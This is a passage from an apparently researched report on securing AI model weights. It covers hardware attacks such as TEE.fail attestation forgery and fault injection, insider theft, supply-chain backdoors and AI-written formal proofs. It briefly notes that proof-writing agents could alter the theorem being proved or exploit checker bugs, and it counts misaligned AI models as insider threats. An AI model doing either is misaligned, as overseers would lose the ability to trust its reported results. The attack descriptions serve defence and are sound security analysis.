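| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Fourth- and fifth-generation Intel Xeon, Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 | Extracted keys and forged Intel attestations |

TEE.fail doesn't break the encryption itself. It exploits the fact that the encryption is deterministic. For a key *k*, an address *a* and data *d*, the memory receives

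c = E(k, a, d)

The same data at the same address therefore always produces the same encrypted value. An observer who can't decrypt anything can still see when a value repeats. If a program works through a secret key piece by piece, and each piece can have only a few values, these repetitions can reveal the whole key. Mixing a number that changes with every write into the encryption would hide the repetitions. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers was stronger in this respect but covered only 512 megabytes, and the company gave up some of that strength to protect a terabyte.

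The attackers used this weakness to extract, from a fully updated machine, the key that certifies an Intel processor's attestations. With the key, they could sign attestations for any computer, including an unprotected one. They could also present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, so they ran programs on graphics processors without any protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation.

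An AI lab can set up a server to release the key to its weights only to machines that attest to running approved code. If that server accepts any genuine Intel processor, a thief can extract a signing key from a machine bought anywhere, forge the attestation report, and request the key to the weights. The attack works even if the lab's own machines are uncompromised and the software that checks the report is correct. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only specific processors known to be in a secure place. This stops a thief from using a machine bought elsewhere, but someone who gains physical access to an approved processor can still attack it.

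The chip makers don't plan to fix the problem. AMD announced no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), on the grounds that physical attacks are out of scope for the product. Intel (2025) took the same position and told the researchers that an update couldn't change how existing processors encrypt memory.

That position is reasonable for a company that owns and guards its data centre. The TEE.fail attackers also had to modify the machine's operating system, so a technician with physical access would need administrator access too. The position is harder to accept for a lab that rents its machines, because the people who run the building may have both kinds of access. A lab that wants to reach SL3 has to plan for dishonest employees even in its own building.

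An attacker with physical access to the processor can also try fault injection, which means briefly disturbing the chip's power supply or clock to make it skip an instruction or calculate a wrong result. The gateway uses one comparison, len ≤ B − sent, to decide whether to send a message. If the processor skips the instruction that acts on the result, a message that failed the check can still go out. Programmers can make this harder by repeating the check, so that the attacker has to disturb the chip several times at exactly the right moments.

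### Verified chips and sealed machines

Engineers describe a chip's circuits in a language similar to a programming language, so they can verify the description much as they would a program. They can prove, for example, that a processor design carries out every instruction as its manual specifies. For that design, the theorem replaces one of the hardware assumptions in seL4's proof.

A correctness proof for a processor would cover only the logic of its design. It would not show that the factory built the chip as designed, and it would not prevent Rowhammer, which works on memory chips whose logic is correct. It would cover timing leaks only if the specification included timing, which ordinary instruction sets leave out. Buckley and colleagues have written down the requirements a processor must meet for their theorem to apply, so hardware designers now have a precise statement to prove. Outsiders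 could attempt the proof for an open-source processor like the one with fence.t. For the x86 processors in most AI servers, Intel or AMD would have to do it.

A root of trust is easier to verify. It is a small, separate part of a chip that stores secret keys, checks the signature on each piece of firmware before it runs, and signs attestations. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for roots of trust, so a lab or an outside researcher can inspect them. A verified root of trust could guarantee that a server starts only with approved firmware. It wouldn't show that the firmware is free of bugs, and a check at start-up wouldn't detect a bit that flips an hour later. But it would make one part of the TEE.fail attack harder, because a root of trust can keep its keys inside the chip and off the memory bus. Intel's processors handled their signing key in a program that used main memory, where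 an interposer could observe the traffic.

Thiergart and colleagues want every accelerator in an SL5 data centre to have a root of trust and to control access to its own memory without relying on the host's main processor. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, shows how an accelerator could do this. Forged attestations from an Intel processor would then matter much less, because the lab could send the encrypted weights straight to the accelerator without relying on the host's attestation.

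Other defences try to keep attackers away from the hardware or to detect them. A tamper-responsive device has sensors in its case and erases its keys if someone opens or drills into it. This suits a small device like the gateway, which needs little cooling and holds few keys. A rack of accelerators is much harder to seal because it gives off a lot of heat and needs regular repairs. The SL5 draft calls for shielded racks and for tamper protection around the accelerators' cores and memory, where the weights are unencrypted during computation.

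*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable records of who entered the building. Someone who received a machine's attestation could also check whether anyone had opened the machine. This would address the weakness that TEE.fail exposed, since a signature proves little about a computer if its location and surroundings are unknown. The proposal still needs research and common standards. Accelerators with the features called for in the SL5 draft will also take years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues urge labs to approach manufacturers while new chips are still being designed.

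## Can misconfiguration, insiders and suppliers get round verified software?

Even on perfect hardware, a verified kernel enforces only the policy it is given. seL4's theorems guarantee that no data flows where the policy forbids it. If the policy mistakenly permits a dangerous flow, the kernel allows it and the theorems still hold.

### One channel too many

Suppose a lab runs a weights store, the byte-counting gateway and a network driver as separate components on seL4. It intends only this route out:

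store → gateway → network

One engineer, hunting for a bug, lets the store write to a log. Months later another engineer connects the log to the network so that colleagues can read it from their desks. Each change looks harmless, but together they create a second route:

store → log → network

The weights can now leave without passing the gateway. The proof that sent ≤ B still holds, because the gateway has sent nothing.

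A computer can find this mistake by treating the policy as a map of components and channels, deleting the gateway, and listing everything that data from the store can still reach. If the list includes the network, data can bypass the gateway. The search follows each channel at most once, so it is fast even for thousands of components, and a lab could run it automatically before every policy change.

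Programs also have to start with the rights that the policy describes. When seL4 boots, it gives almost all rights over the machine to one initial program, which distributes them to the others. Developers can describe the intended distribution in a language called capDL and have a standard loader create it. The seL4 team proved that the loader's design produces exactly the distribution described. The original proof didn't cover the loader's C code, so a lab would still have to test that code.

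Cloud services have a similar problem with access policies, lists of rules about who may read or change what. Suppose a rule lets all researchers read any storage area whose name begins with "model-". It works well until someone creates an area called "model-weights-backup". Nobody has changed the rule, but it now exposes the weights. To find such errors, a solver can look for a request *r* for which

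allowed(r) and not intended(r)

is true. If it finds one, it has an example of access that the lab didn't want to give. If it can prove that none exists, the policy is no looser than intended. Amazon Web Services has a tool called Zelkova that translates access policies into formulas for this purpose, and its storage service uses the tool to detect policies that would open data to the public. Somebody still has to write down what is intended, but "only the training team can read checkpoints" is much easier to review than a thousand rules.

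Even widely used policies that experts maintain contain errors. SELinux is part of the Linux kernel that restricts what each program may do, and its policies run to thousands of rules. Researchers at Zhejiang University in China wrote a formal definition of its policy language and used a tool called the K Framework to generate a simulator and a prover from it. A user can state a requirement, such as confidentiality, and check whether the rules satisfy it. According to *Система формальной верификации нашла бреши в стандартных политиках SELinux* (2026), an article in the Russian trade publication Открытые системы, tests of a prototype found contradictions, hidden conflicts and excessive privileges in both SELinux's reference policy and the policy that isolates apps and system services in Android. The article doesn't specify how many of these an attacker could exploit, and an unnecessary privilege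 is often harmless until something else goes wrong.

AI labs have exposed their own secrets by mistake. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, an article on an investors' website, reports that Anthropic left details of its unreleased Mythos model in a publicly accessible database and later exposed nearly 2,000 files of source code for about three hours. OpenAI accidentally offered unreleased models to some subscribers through a menu in its coding product, and they tried the models before the company removed access. None of these mistakes exposed model weights. A policy check could probably have caught the open database if somebody had included the database in the check.

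### The insider with a valid login

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts how attackers might steal research ideas from an AI lab. The experts rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

The best-documented case involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* summarises the evidence at trial. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents from Google's network to a personal cloud account. The documents described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was founding another. He told investors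 that he could adapt Google's designs to build an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He upheld the theft counts, each of which carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, a $2,500 fine and almost $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding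 (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). Ding is appealing against his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The judge found Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding still kept it up for almost a year and got the documents out. He used privileged access from his job, so a proof that Google's software enforced its permissions correctly would not have stopped him from reading them.

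A byte limit wouldn't have helped either. At 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages of text come to about six megabytes, and a gateway with a four-billion-byte limit could let that out more than 600 times. The limit is meant to protect weights, and as far as the charges show, Ding did not take any.

There may well be more cases than the public knows about. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach in April but did not tell the public, because it believed the hacker had no government ties and had taken no customer data.

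### Approval by two people

Software can't judge an employee's motives, but it can refuse to act on one person's word. Under a two-person rule, a program carries out a sensitive request *r*, such as exporting a model, only if

a ≠ b, and both *a* and *b* have signed r

where *a* and *b* are on the list of custodians, the people who may approve such requests. The program that checks this can be as small as the gateway, so proving it correct is realistic.

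The program compares accounts, not people, so an administrator who can create a second account can approve a request alone. The specification must require each signature to cover the whole request, including the destination, or someone could collect two approvals for one export and use them for another. It must also require the program to accept each pair of signatures only once. Otherwise an attacker could replay an old approval, much as the HACMS red team replayed flight commands.

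Cryptography can enforce the same rule without a program that says yes or no. Thiergart and colleagues suggest split knowledge, in which no one person holds a whole key. In the simplest version, the lab picks a random string A as long as the key K and computes a second string B:

B = K ⊕ A

One custodian keeps string A and another keeps string B. Together they can recover the key K, since A ⊕ B = K. Either string alone reveals nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a matching value of the other string. But the machine that joins the strings holds the whole key, and a custodian who can read its memory can get the key without the other custodian's string. That machine therefore needs strong isolation and is a good candidate for verification.

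To see how much a two-person rule can help, imagine 20 custodians, each with a 1% chance of being corrupt. The figures are invented, but the comparison is useful. If one person can release the weights, the chance that at least one of the 20 is corrupt is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If a release needs two people, the chance that at least two are corrupt is

1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 1.7%

With only five custodians, the second figure falls to about 0.1%, so cutting the number of custodians helps roughly as much as adding the rule.

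The calculation assumes that custodians are compromised independently of each other, which is probably false if the attacker is a state. An intelligence service that has recruited one custodian can ask which of the others are in debt or have family abroad. The software also can't distinguish a willing signature from one given under threat. A lab could make the program notify the other custodians of an approval and wait a day before acting on it, so that they have a chance to object. The delay would be inconvenient but probably tolerable for something as rare as moving a whole model.

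### What happened at Binance

Attackers don't have to recruit two people if they can take over two computers. In October 2026, hackers stole cryptocurrency worth $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation. Binance's own report describes almost five months of preparation, according to a Reuters account in the Straits Times, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026).

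In June, a member of the team that develops Binance's wallets (the systems that store or trade cryptocurrency) downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with and advertised so that it appeared above the real one in a search engine. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the wallet team. In September, another engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through a sham recruitment process, including a video meeting with the chief executive of a company that didn't exist, and downloaded malicious code. On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they launched the theft from one developer's computer with credentials stolen from the other.

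The published account doesn't say whether Binance required two developers to approve a transfer. If Binance did require this, and the developers approved transfers from their ordinary computers, the hackers might have been able to supply both approvals. A lab should therefore keep each custodian's signing key on a separate small device with its own screen. Otherwise, whoever controls the custodian's computer can display one request and have the custodian sign another. Such a device needs little code, so a lab could realistically verify it.

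The internal AI tool should concern AI labs, which give such tools far more access than most companies do. A tool that can act on many employees' machines is a channel between those machines, so it belongs on the map of components. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned or compromised AI models as a form of insider threat, but their first draft includes no measures specifically against such models.

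Binance was also slow to stop the theft. The hackers moved 233 million units of one currency out of five wallets in four minutes, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the attack began. Suspending withdrawals wasn't enough, and staff had to work out new procedures for revoking the hackers' authorisations while the theft continued.

Stealing weights takes longer because they are so large, but not necessarily long enough for anyone to notice. An ordinary one-gigabit-per-second line can carry 1.8 terabytes in four hours, more than the whole file in the gateway example. The gateway would have stopped the transfer after four gigabytes, whether or not anyone had noticed. A lab can't freeze a stolen copy of its weights, whereas Binance could at least freeze about $2.85 billion of the assets and promise to repay its customers.

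### Vetting

Since software can't detect a corrupt custodian, the lab has to choose its custodians well. Thiergart and colleagues propose five sensitivity levels for staff, based on how much access each job gives to the protected models and critical infrastructure:

| Level | Checks | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Background disclosure form; periodic criminal-record checks | Standard confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
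| 3 | As above, with closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Adds verified interviews with the employee and referees | Report travel; accept two-person approval |
| 5 (custodians of the weights) | As for level 4, with intensive monitoring | Special protocols; restrictions after leaving the company |

The lab would rescreen people at the lowest level every 18 months and those at the highest every 13 months. Any two-person approval concerning the weights must include at least one level 5 custodian. Only level 5 staff may enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present there at all times. This would make it harder for a lone technician to plug in a cable that bypasses the gateway.

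The rules for level 3 would have applied to Ding, who was negotiating with one foreign company and running another while he worked for Google. But a reporting rule depends on the employee's honesty, and someone stealing documents is unlikely to declare the company he is stealing them for. The rule helps mainly if the lab checks independently, for example by searching company registers.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be good enough. Their disclosure form is modelled on the US government's form for security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. It can't check intelligence files to see whether a foreign spy agency has already approached a candidate. The draft therefore leaves open whether labs will need government help, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. Brass-Gershovich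 and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about protecting research ideas at the two highest levels.

### Suppliers

A lab also trusts the many people who write the code and make the equipment it buys, though it will never vet them. Attackers can put malicious code into a package that thousands of companies download automatically. In 2026 OpenAI responded to an attack involving Axios, a popular JavaScript library, and told users to get its apps only from official pages or in-app updates.

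The usual defence is for the supplier to sign each file, so that the customer's computer rejects it if anyone has changed it since. But this check doesn't detect tampering that happened before the signing. In the attack on SolarWinds, discovered in 2020, hackers inserted malicious code while the company was building its network-management software. The company then signed the result and sent it to customers.

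Reproducible builds address that gap. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file, down to the last bit. Independent parties can then build the program and compare results, and a company whose build system has been adding code will get a different file from everyone else. In March 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool for Linux. It relied on a build script that was in the release archives but not in the public source repository. Anyone who had built XZ Utils from the repository and compared it with the official release could have noticed a difference.

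The proof for verified software is usually about source code, so other checks are needed to connect it to the binary a machine runs. A reproducible build shows that a binary comes from that source, a signature shows that the lab has received the same binary, and attestation shows that the machine has loaded it. If everyone uses the same malicious compiler, their binaries will match, so a reproducible build won't reveal a backdoor the compiler added. On some processors, seL4 has a separate proof that the binary matches the C code, which would fail if the compiler had added a backdoor.

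The lab also doesn't have to trust whoever supplied a proof, because it can run the proof checker itself, and a sound checker won't accept a false proof. A dishonest supplier would have to tamper with the specification instead, perhaps by replacing "the bytes that left the gateway" with "the value of the counter". The lab should therefore keep its own copy of the specification and require people to review any change to it.

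None of this works for chips, because the lab can't rebuild one and compare. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can alter a chip during manufacture can bypass every other protection. They want labs to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm for instance that the chips reject unsigned firmware and keep the host out of their memory. They also call for X-ray and electrical inspection of critical hardware. Sampling works well against a fault that affects the whole delivery, but badly against a careful attacker. If 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000 have a backdoor and the lab tests 100, the chance that the sample includes even one of the 10 is about

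1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

And a backdoor that waits for a secret signal would probably pass the test anyway.

It may be more practical to design the system so that one bad chip isn't enough to leak the weights. For links between sites, the draft requires two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that an attacker has to defeat both. A lab could likewise put two gateways in series, with processors from different suppliers. If the inner gateway has a backdoor, the outer one still stops sending after B bytes. A backdoor in the outer gateway could remove its own limit, but the inner one would still pass it at most B bytes of the weights.

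## What does verification cost now that AI writes proofs?

A lab that followed every suggestion so far would need to verify the gateway, the gateway's network driver, the program that checks for two approvals, and the custodians' signing devices. A few years ago, the cost would have ruled out most of these proofs.

### The price of seL4

seL4's developers spent about 2 person-years designing and building the kernel and 11 proving it correct, plus another 9 on proof tools and libraries. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the original proof at 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. With the security theorems that followed, the proofs grew to about 480,000 lines and the kernel to about 10,000. CompCert, the verified compiler, needed less. Its proofs are eight times as long as its code, according to Dafny's *The Cost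 of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

At 11 person-years for 10,000 lines, a million lines of code would take

11 × 1,000,000 / 10,000 = 1,100 person-years

Verifying the code would take 100 specialists eleven years, and by then hardly anyone would still be running that version.

The true figure could be higher, because the parts of a large program can interfere with each other. Suppose the million lines consist of 100 modules, each the size of seL4. They form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. If one person needed a month to show that two modules don't interfere, checking every pair would add more than 400 person-years. But if a verified kernel keeps the modules apart, only the pairs that communicate need this work. The true figure could also be lower, because the second project could reuse many of the tools from the first, and because most programs are easier to reason about than a kernel, which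 manages memory directly. The figure of 1,100 person-years is therefore only a rough guide to how much work the old methods would have taken.

### How the agents work

AI agents now do most of this labour. A person approves the specification, and the agents search for a proof. If the proof checker rejects an attempt, the agents read the error message and try again. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) called writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, because it doesn't matter if they make things up. A false step wastes some computing time, but the checker keeps it out of the finished proof.

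The checker also makes long proofs possible, because it can verify each step separately. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and an agent gets each one right half the time. The chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one attempt is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. If the checker tests each step as the agent writes it, the agent needs two attempts per step on average, or about 200 in all. In practice, the agent also has to find a useful set of steps, and it may waste days trying to prove a step that turns out to be false.

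Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. It produced 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. On a smaller scale, a Microsoft team used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures within weeks, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

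People outside the big labs can afford this too. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes using Claude, on an ordinary paid subscription, to prove a recent theorem in financial mathematics. In three weeks, Claude finished a proof of more than 100,000 lines in Isabelle, the software used for seL4's proofs. Traytel mostly told it to keep going. At the seL4 team's pace of about 18,000 lines per person-year, 100,000 lines would have taken five or six person-years. That comparison overstates the AI's advantage if its proofs are longer than they need to be, and proving a theorem about finance is a different task from verifying a kernel.

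Traytel also admits to being "quite clueless" about the subject. So a person can now obtain a correct proof without being able to judge whether it proves the right statement, which would be dangerous in a security project.

An agent could also tamper with the statement being proved, as a dishonest supplier might. The software around the checker therefore has to compare the finished theorem with the version a person approved and list any assumptions the agent added. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) notes that a tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to do this for Lean. Such tools also have to guard against agents exploiting bugs in the checker.

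### 123 libraries that don't crash

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied the method to existing software on a large scale. They started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds random inputs to open-source libraries and looks for crashes. Each of its fuzz tests is a small program that passes an input to some part of a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact property. For each compiled test program T, Claude proved that

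for every input *x* smaller than 64 MB, T(x) exits normally

which means without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition that the test's programmer wrote into the code). There are more than 2⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ such inputs, so random testing could never have covered more than a tiny fraction of them.

Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proofs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The work took a few weeks. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). Claude also fixed the hundreds of errors it found, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

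The theorem is much weaker than seL4's. An encryption library that returned every message unencrypted would satisfy it, unless a test checked for that. The theorem also doesn't cover functions that no test calls.

Even the choice of test input can determine whether a proof attempt catches an error. The faulty version of the byte-counting gateway fails only on a single message of at least 294,967,296 bytes. Suppose a test asserts that no more than B bytes have left the gateway. If the test's input is the messages themselves, 64 MB is too little to trigger the error, so Claude could have proved the faulty gateway safe. If the input is a list of message lengths, eight bytes are enough to trigger it, and the proof would fail.

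The proofs also assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a RISC-V processor, with all the library code built into one file. As Anthropic pointed out, most people run these libraries on other processors and load the code from shared files.

### Signal and a whole Linux program

In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, published in November, Chaudhuri and colleagues aimed for a stronger property of a single piece of software, Signal's library. Their theorems include forward secrecy (a thief who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages) and post-compromise security (a conversation can become private again after such a theft).

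A person guided one agent in writing the specification, and other agents then found symbolic and computational proofs on their own. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption cannot be broken without the key, which makes it easier to explore everything an attacker might do with the messages. A computational proof more realistically treats the attacker as a program with limited computing power. It shows that the attacker can succeed only with a very small probability, provided that the underlying mathematical problems are hard.

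EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the agents verified a small command-line program linked with the library, but only the parts that set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. The computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers, while a symbolic proof covers the secrecy of the set-up against a future quantum computer. The proofs exclude the key generation code, which someone has to check separately because predictable keys would let an attacker read the messages even if every theorem were true.

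To test their specification, the researchers put two old bugs back into the program, and the agents proved that each bug violated one of the symbolic theorems. Negative testing like this would have exposed the gap in IronFleet's specification, and AI makes it practical to do routinely.

The whole project, including the 6.5 million lines of proof, took four weeks. At 100 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to check the 26,000 lines of definitions the proof depends on, so human review could take longer than all of the agents' work. The next project should take less work because it can reuse the part of those definitions that describes the processor.

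Leip makes the same distinction between one-time work and work that recurs with every program. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 began work on x86 in mid-September and published their first result six weeks later. They first had to build a model in Lean of how a 64-bit x86 processor runs a program under Linux. That model can be reused, but each new program needs its own specification and proof.

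x86 is harder than RISC-V because even a trivial program runs a lot of complicated code. On x86, the usual C library executes about ten times as many different instructions before the program proper begins as the smaller library that Anthropic used. One routine, which only compares two pieces of text, has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, against 14 instructions and 4 jumps in the RISC-V version.

According to the resulting theorem, every run that reaches the program's main function ends in the specified way. The theorem allows a crash before that point but limits what the program may do until then. It also assumes one processor model, because the C library chooses different routines for different processors. A lab that replaced its servers might therefore have to extend the proof.

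### What AI hasn't made cheap

*Specifications.* AI systems can write specifications too, and in one test they did better than people. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three AI systems on CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming tasks. Each task has an English description and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. Each system had to write its own specification from the description and then prove it equivalent to the reference.

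In its first run, Claude Opus 4.6 managed this for only 59 tasks. It attributed 66 of the failures to errors in the reference and 9 to errors in its own specification. The full audit found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. Across all its attempts, the best system produced an arguably valid specification for 98.8% of the tasks. The AI systems judged validity themselves, although the researchers inspected Claude's results.

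In another 22 of Claude's failures, the two specifications were both reasonable readings of the same English description. More computing power doesn't do much to resolve this ambiguity. When Claude wrote several versions for the tasks it had not yet solved, only 15 of 290 matched the reference.

A lab could use such disagreements by asking several AI systems to specify the gateway independently and then trying to prove the versions equivalent. If one version counted message headers towards the limit and another didn't, the proof would fail and a person would have to decide whether headers count. This wouldn't catch a mistake that all the versions shared. It also wouldn't reveal that no program could satisfy any of the versions, because any two unsatisfiable specifications are equivalent. And CLEVER's tasks are short exercises with a description to work from, but nobody has a paragraph of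 English that settles what a secure hypervisor must do.

*Models of the environment.* Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. Their employer sells this expertise, but Keles makes a similar point. People still have to validate the models of the processor and Linux that proofs about compiled programs rely on.

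Testing can help show whether a formal description matches the real system. Anthropic and Theorem also had Claude write an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. OpenNET reports that they then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. Engineers could compare a model of a processor with the real chip in the same way.

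Such models are only beginning to appear for accelerators. Alcides Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that the start-up SF-Tensor is writing a Lean description of PTX, Nvidia's low-level language for GPU programs. But Nvidia's tools translate PTX further before a chip runs it, so a proof about PTX code would still rely on that translation being correct.

The Anthropic and Zellic models both describe single-threaded programs, so neither covers concurrency. The steps of two threads can interleave in 184,756 orders if each thread takes 10 steps, and in about 138 billion if each takes 20. A proof doesn't have to list every order, but it needs rules about which thread may touch which data at each moment, and a model of how processor cores share memory.

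AI can already find errors of this kind without a complete proof. According to Tolmach and Klaus, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code team had Claude Opus 5.5 describe one of the company's software kits in formal languages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 fixes for bugs and race conditions (errors that appear only when threads run in a certain order). The exercise did not show that the remaining code was correct.

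*Changes.* A proof about a compiled program applies to that exact file. If a developer changes one line and recompiles, many addresses in the file shift, and the agents may have to repair hundreds of thousands of lines of proof. They can do so without help, so the cost is mainly computing time. If the change only makes the program faster, there is a shortcut:

if new(x) = old(x) for every input *x*, then whatever the developers proved about the old program's results also holds for the new one

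Fonseca describes an example from the AI company Harmonic, whose agent proved that a faster version of a C library for arithmetic on large numbers was equivalent to the original. Here the original code serves as the specification. That approach doesn't cover timing, and it doesn't work when the program is supposed to do something new. A person then has to approve a new specification, which could become the largest cost for software that changes every day.

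People also have to use the verified code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three reasons verification is rare: missing tools, high costs, and verified programs that nobody adopts. AI has helped most with the costs. Adoption should be easier for an AI lab than for the software industry as a whole, since the lab decides what runs on its own servers.

### Cheaper attacks

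AI has reduced the effort of finding flaws at least as much as the effort of finding proofs. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its testers had the model look for bugs in open-source libraries, and it found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws with little or no prompting (Axios, *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. By late May it had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects, and Anthropic estimated that 6,202 of these were of high or critical severity (Ticong, *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, 2026).

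Repairs have not kept up with the discovery of flaws. By 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 5,087 flaws that the company had reported to 680 projects after human review. Anthropic knew of patches for only 629 of them, about 12%. An attacker with a similar model could find many of the others.

This favours attackers in the short run. They need only one usable flaw, and they can search all the software a lab runs, including drivers and old libraries that nobody has time to verify. They can also use the same models to look for gaps in the specifications of verified programs.

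Galois, the company that developed the Ivory language for DARPA's quadcopter, expects proofs to turn this around. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI can automate proofs, security may no longer depend on a race to patch the next flaw. Galois sells verification, but a simple calculation supports its case. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and the defender's AI finds each of them with a probability of 99%. The chance that at least one remains is

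1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and next year's models may find it. A proof of memory safety removes every flaw of that type at once. A better model doesn't help the attacker find a memory error that isn't there, though it may help with errors the proof doesn't cover.

Whether the attacker or the defender gains therefore depends on the software. A small program that has one clear rule and rarely changes, such as the gateway, now strongly favours the defender, because the proof takes little work and the specification is short enough to review thoroughly. But a lab's training software is huge, runs on thousands of machines at once and changes constantly, so for now an attacker with a good model will probably find a way in faster than the lab can prove there is none.

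### Could everything be verified by 2027?

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving forecast that compilers, the Linux kernel and major chips would be verified by 2027.

The amount of proof required is no longer a good argument against verifying large systems. If the Linux kernel has 30 million lines and each needs 23 lines of proof, as in the original seL4 project, the total is 690 million lines. That is about four times as many as Claude wrote in a few weeks for the open-source libraries, and the number of AI agents can grow much faster than the number of verification specialists could.

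The argument against the forecast is that AI has reduced the work of writing proofs more than the other work verification requires. Linux runs on many cores at once and controls thousands of kinds of device, many of them poorly documented. It has no complete specification, and its developers release a new version about every two months. Chip makers keep their designs secret, so only the makers can verify them.

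| Target | What exists at the end of 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Compilers | CompCert, with a proof for most of its stages; proofs about compiled programs, which don't depend on a compiler | Proofs for GCC and LLVM, which most software uses |
| Linux kernel | A proof that its version of zlib follows the published standard | A model of many cores and devices; a specification of the rest |
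| Major chips | AI tools that verify hardware designs; early work on Nvidia's PTX | Proofs about the designs of the processors and accelerators that labs buy |

Whether Irving's forecast comes true also depends on what "verified" means. Proving that one configuration of Linux never corrupts its memory would be far easier than proving that it does everything correctly, so the forecast could hold for the first property and fail for the second. Keles wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and to name the program and the property each time.

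Compilers look the most likely of the three to be verified, because a compiler can run on a single thread and has a fairly clear task, and CompCert has shown that the proof is possible. For Linux, a proof of memory safety by the end of 2027 is plausible at the current pace, but a proof of full correctness is much less plausible. Chips are the most doubtful, and even if Intel or Nvidia finished a proof next year, it wouldn't change the servers that labs have already bought. A lab that wants to be ready by 2028 shouldn't wait for any of these. But a memory-safe Linux kernel would be worth having as soon as it exists, because an attacker who broke into a training server would find it much harder to get root access.

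## Which parts of an AI lab's software can be verified?

A lab can't wait for a verified Linux, so it has to choose which programs to verify now and how to contain the rest. The byte-counting gateway is an obvious choice, while verifying the lab's training code isn't feasible yet. Most other software falls between these two cases.

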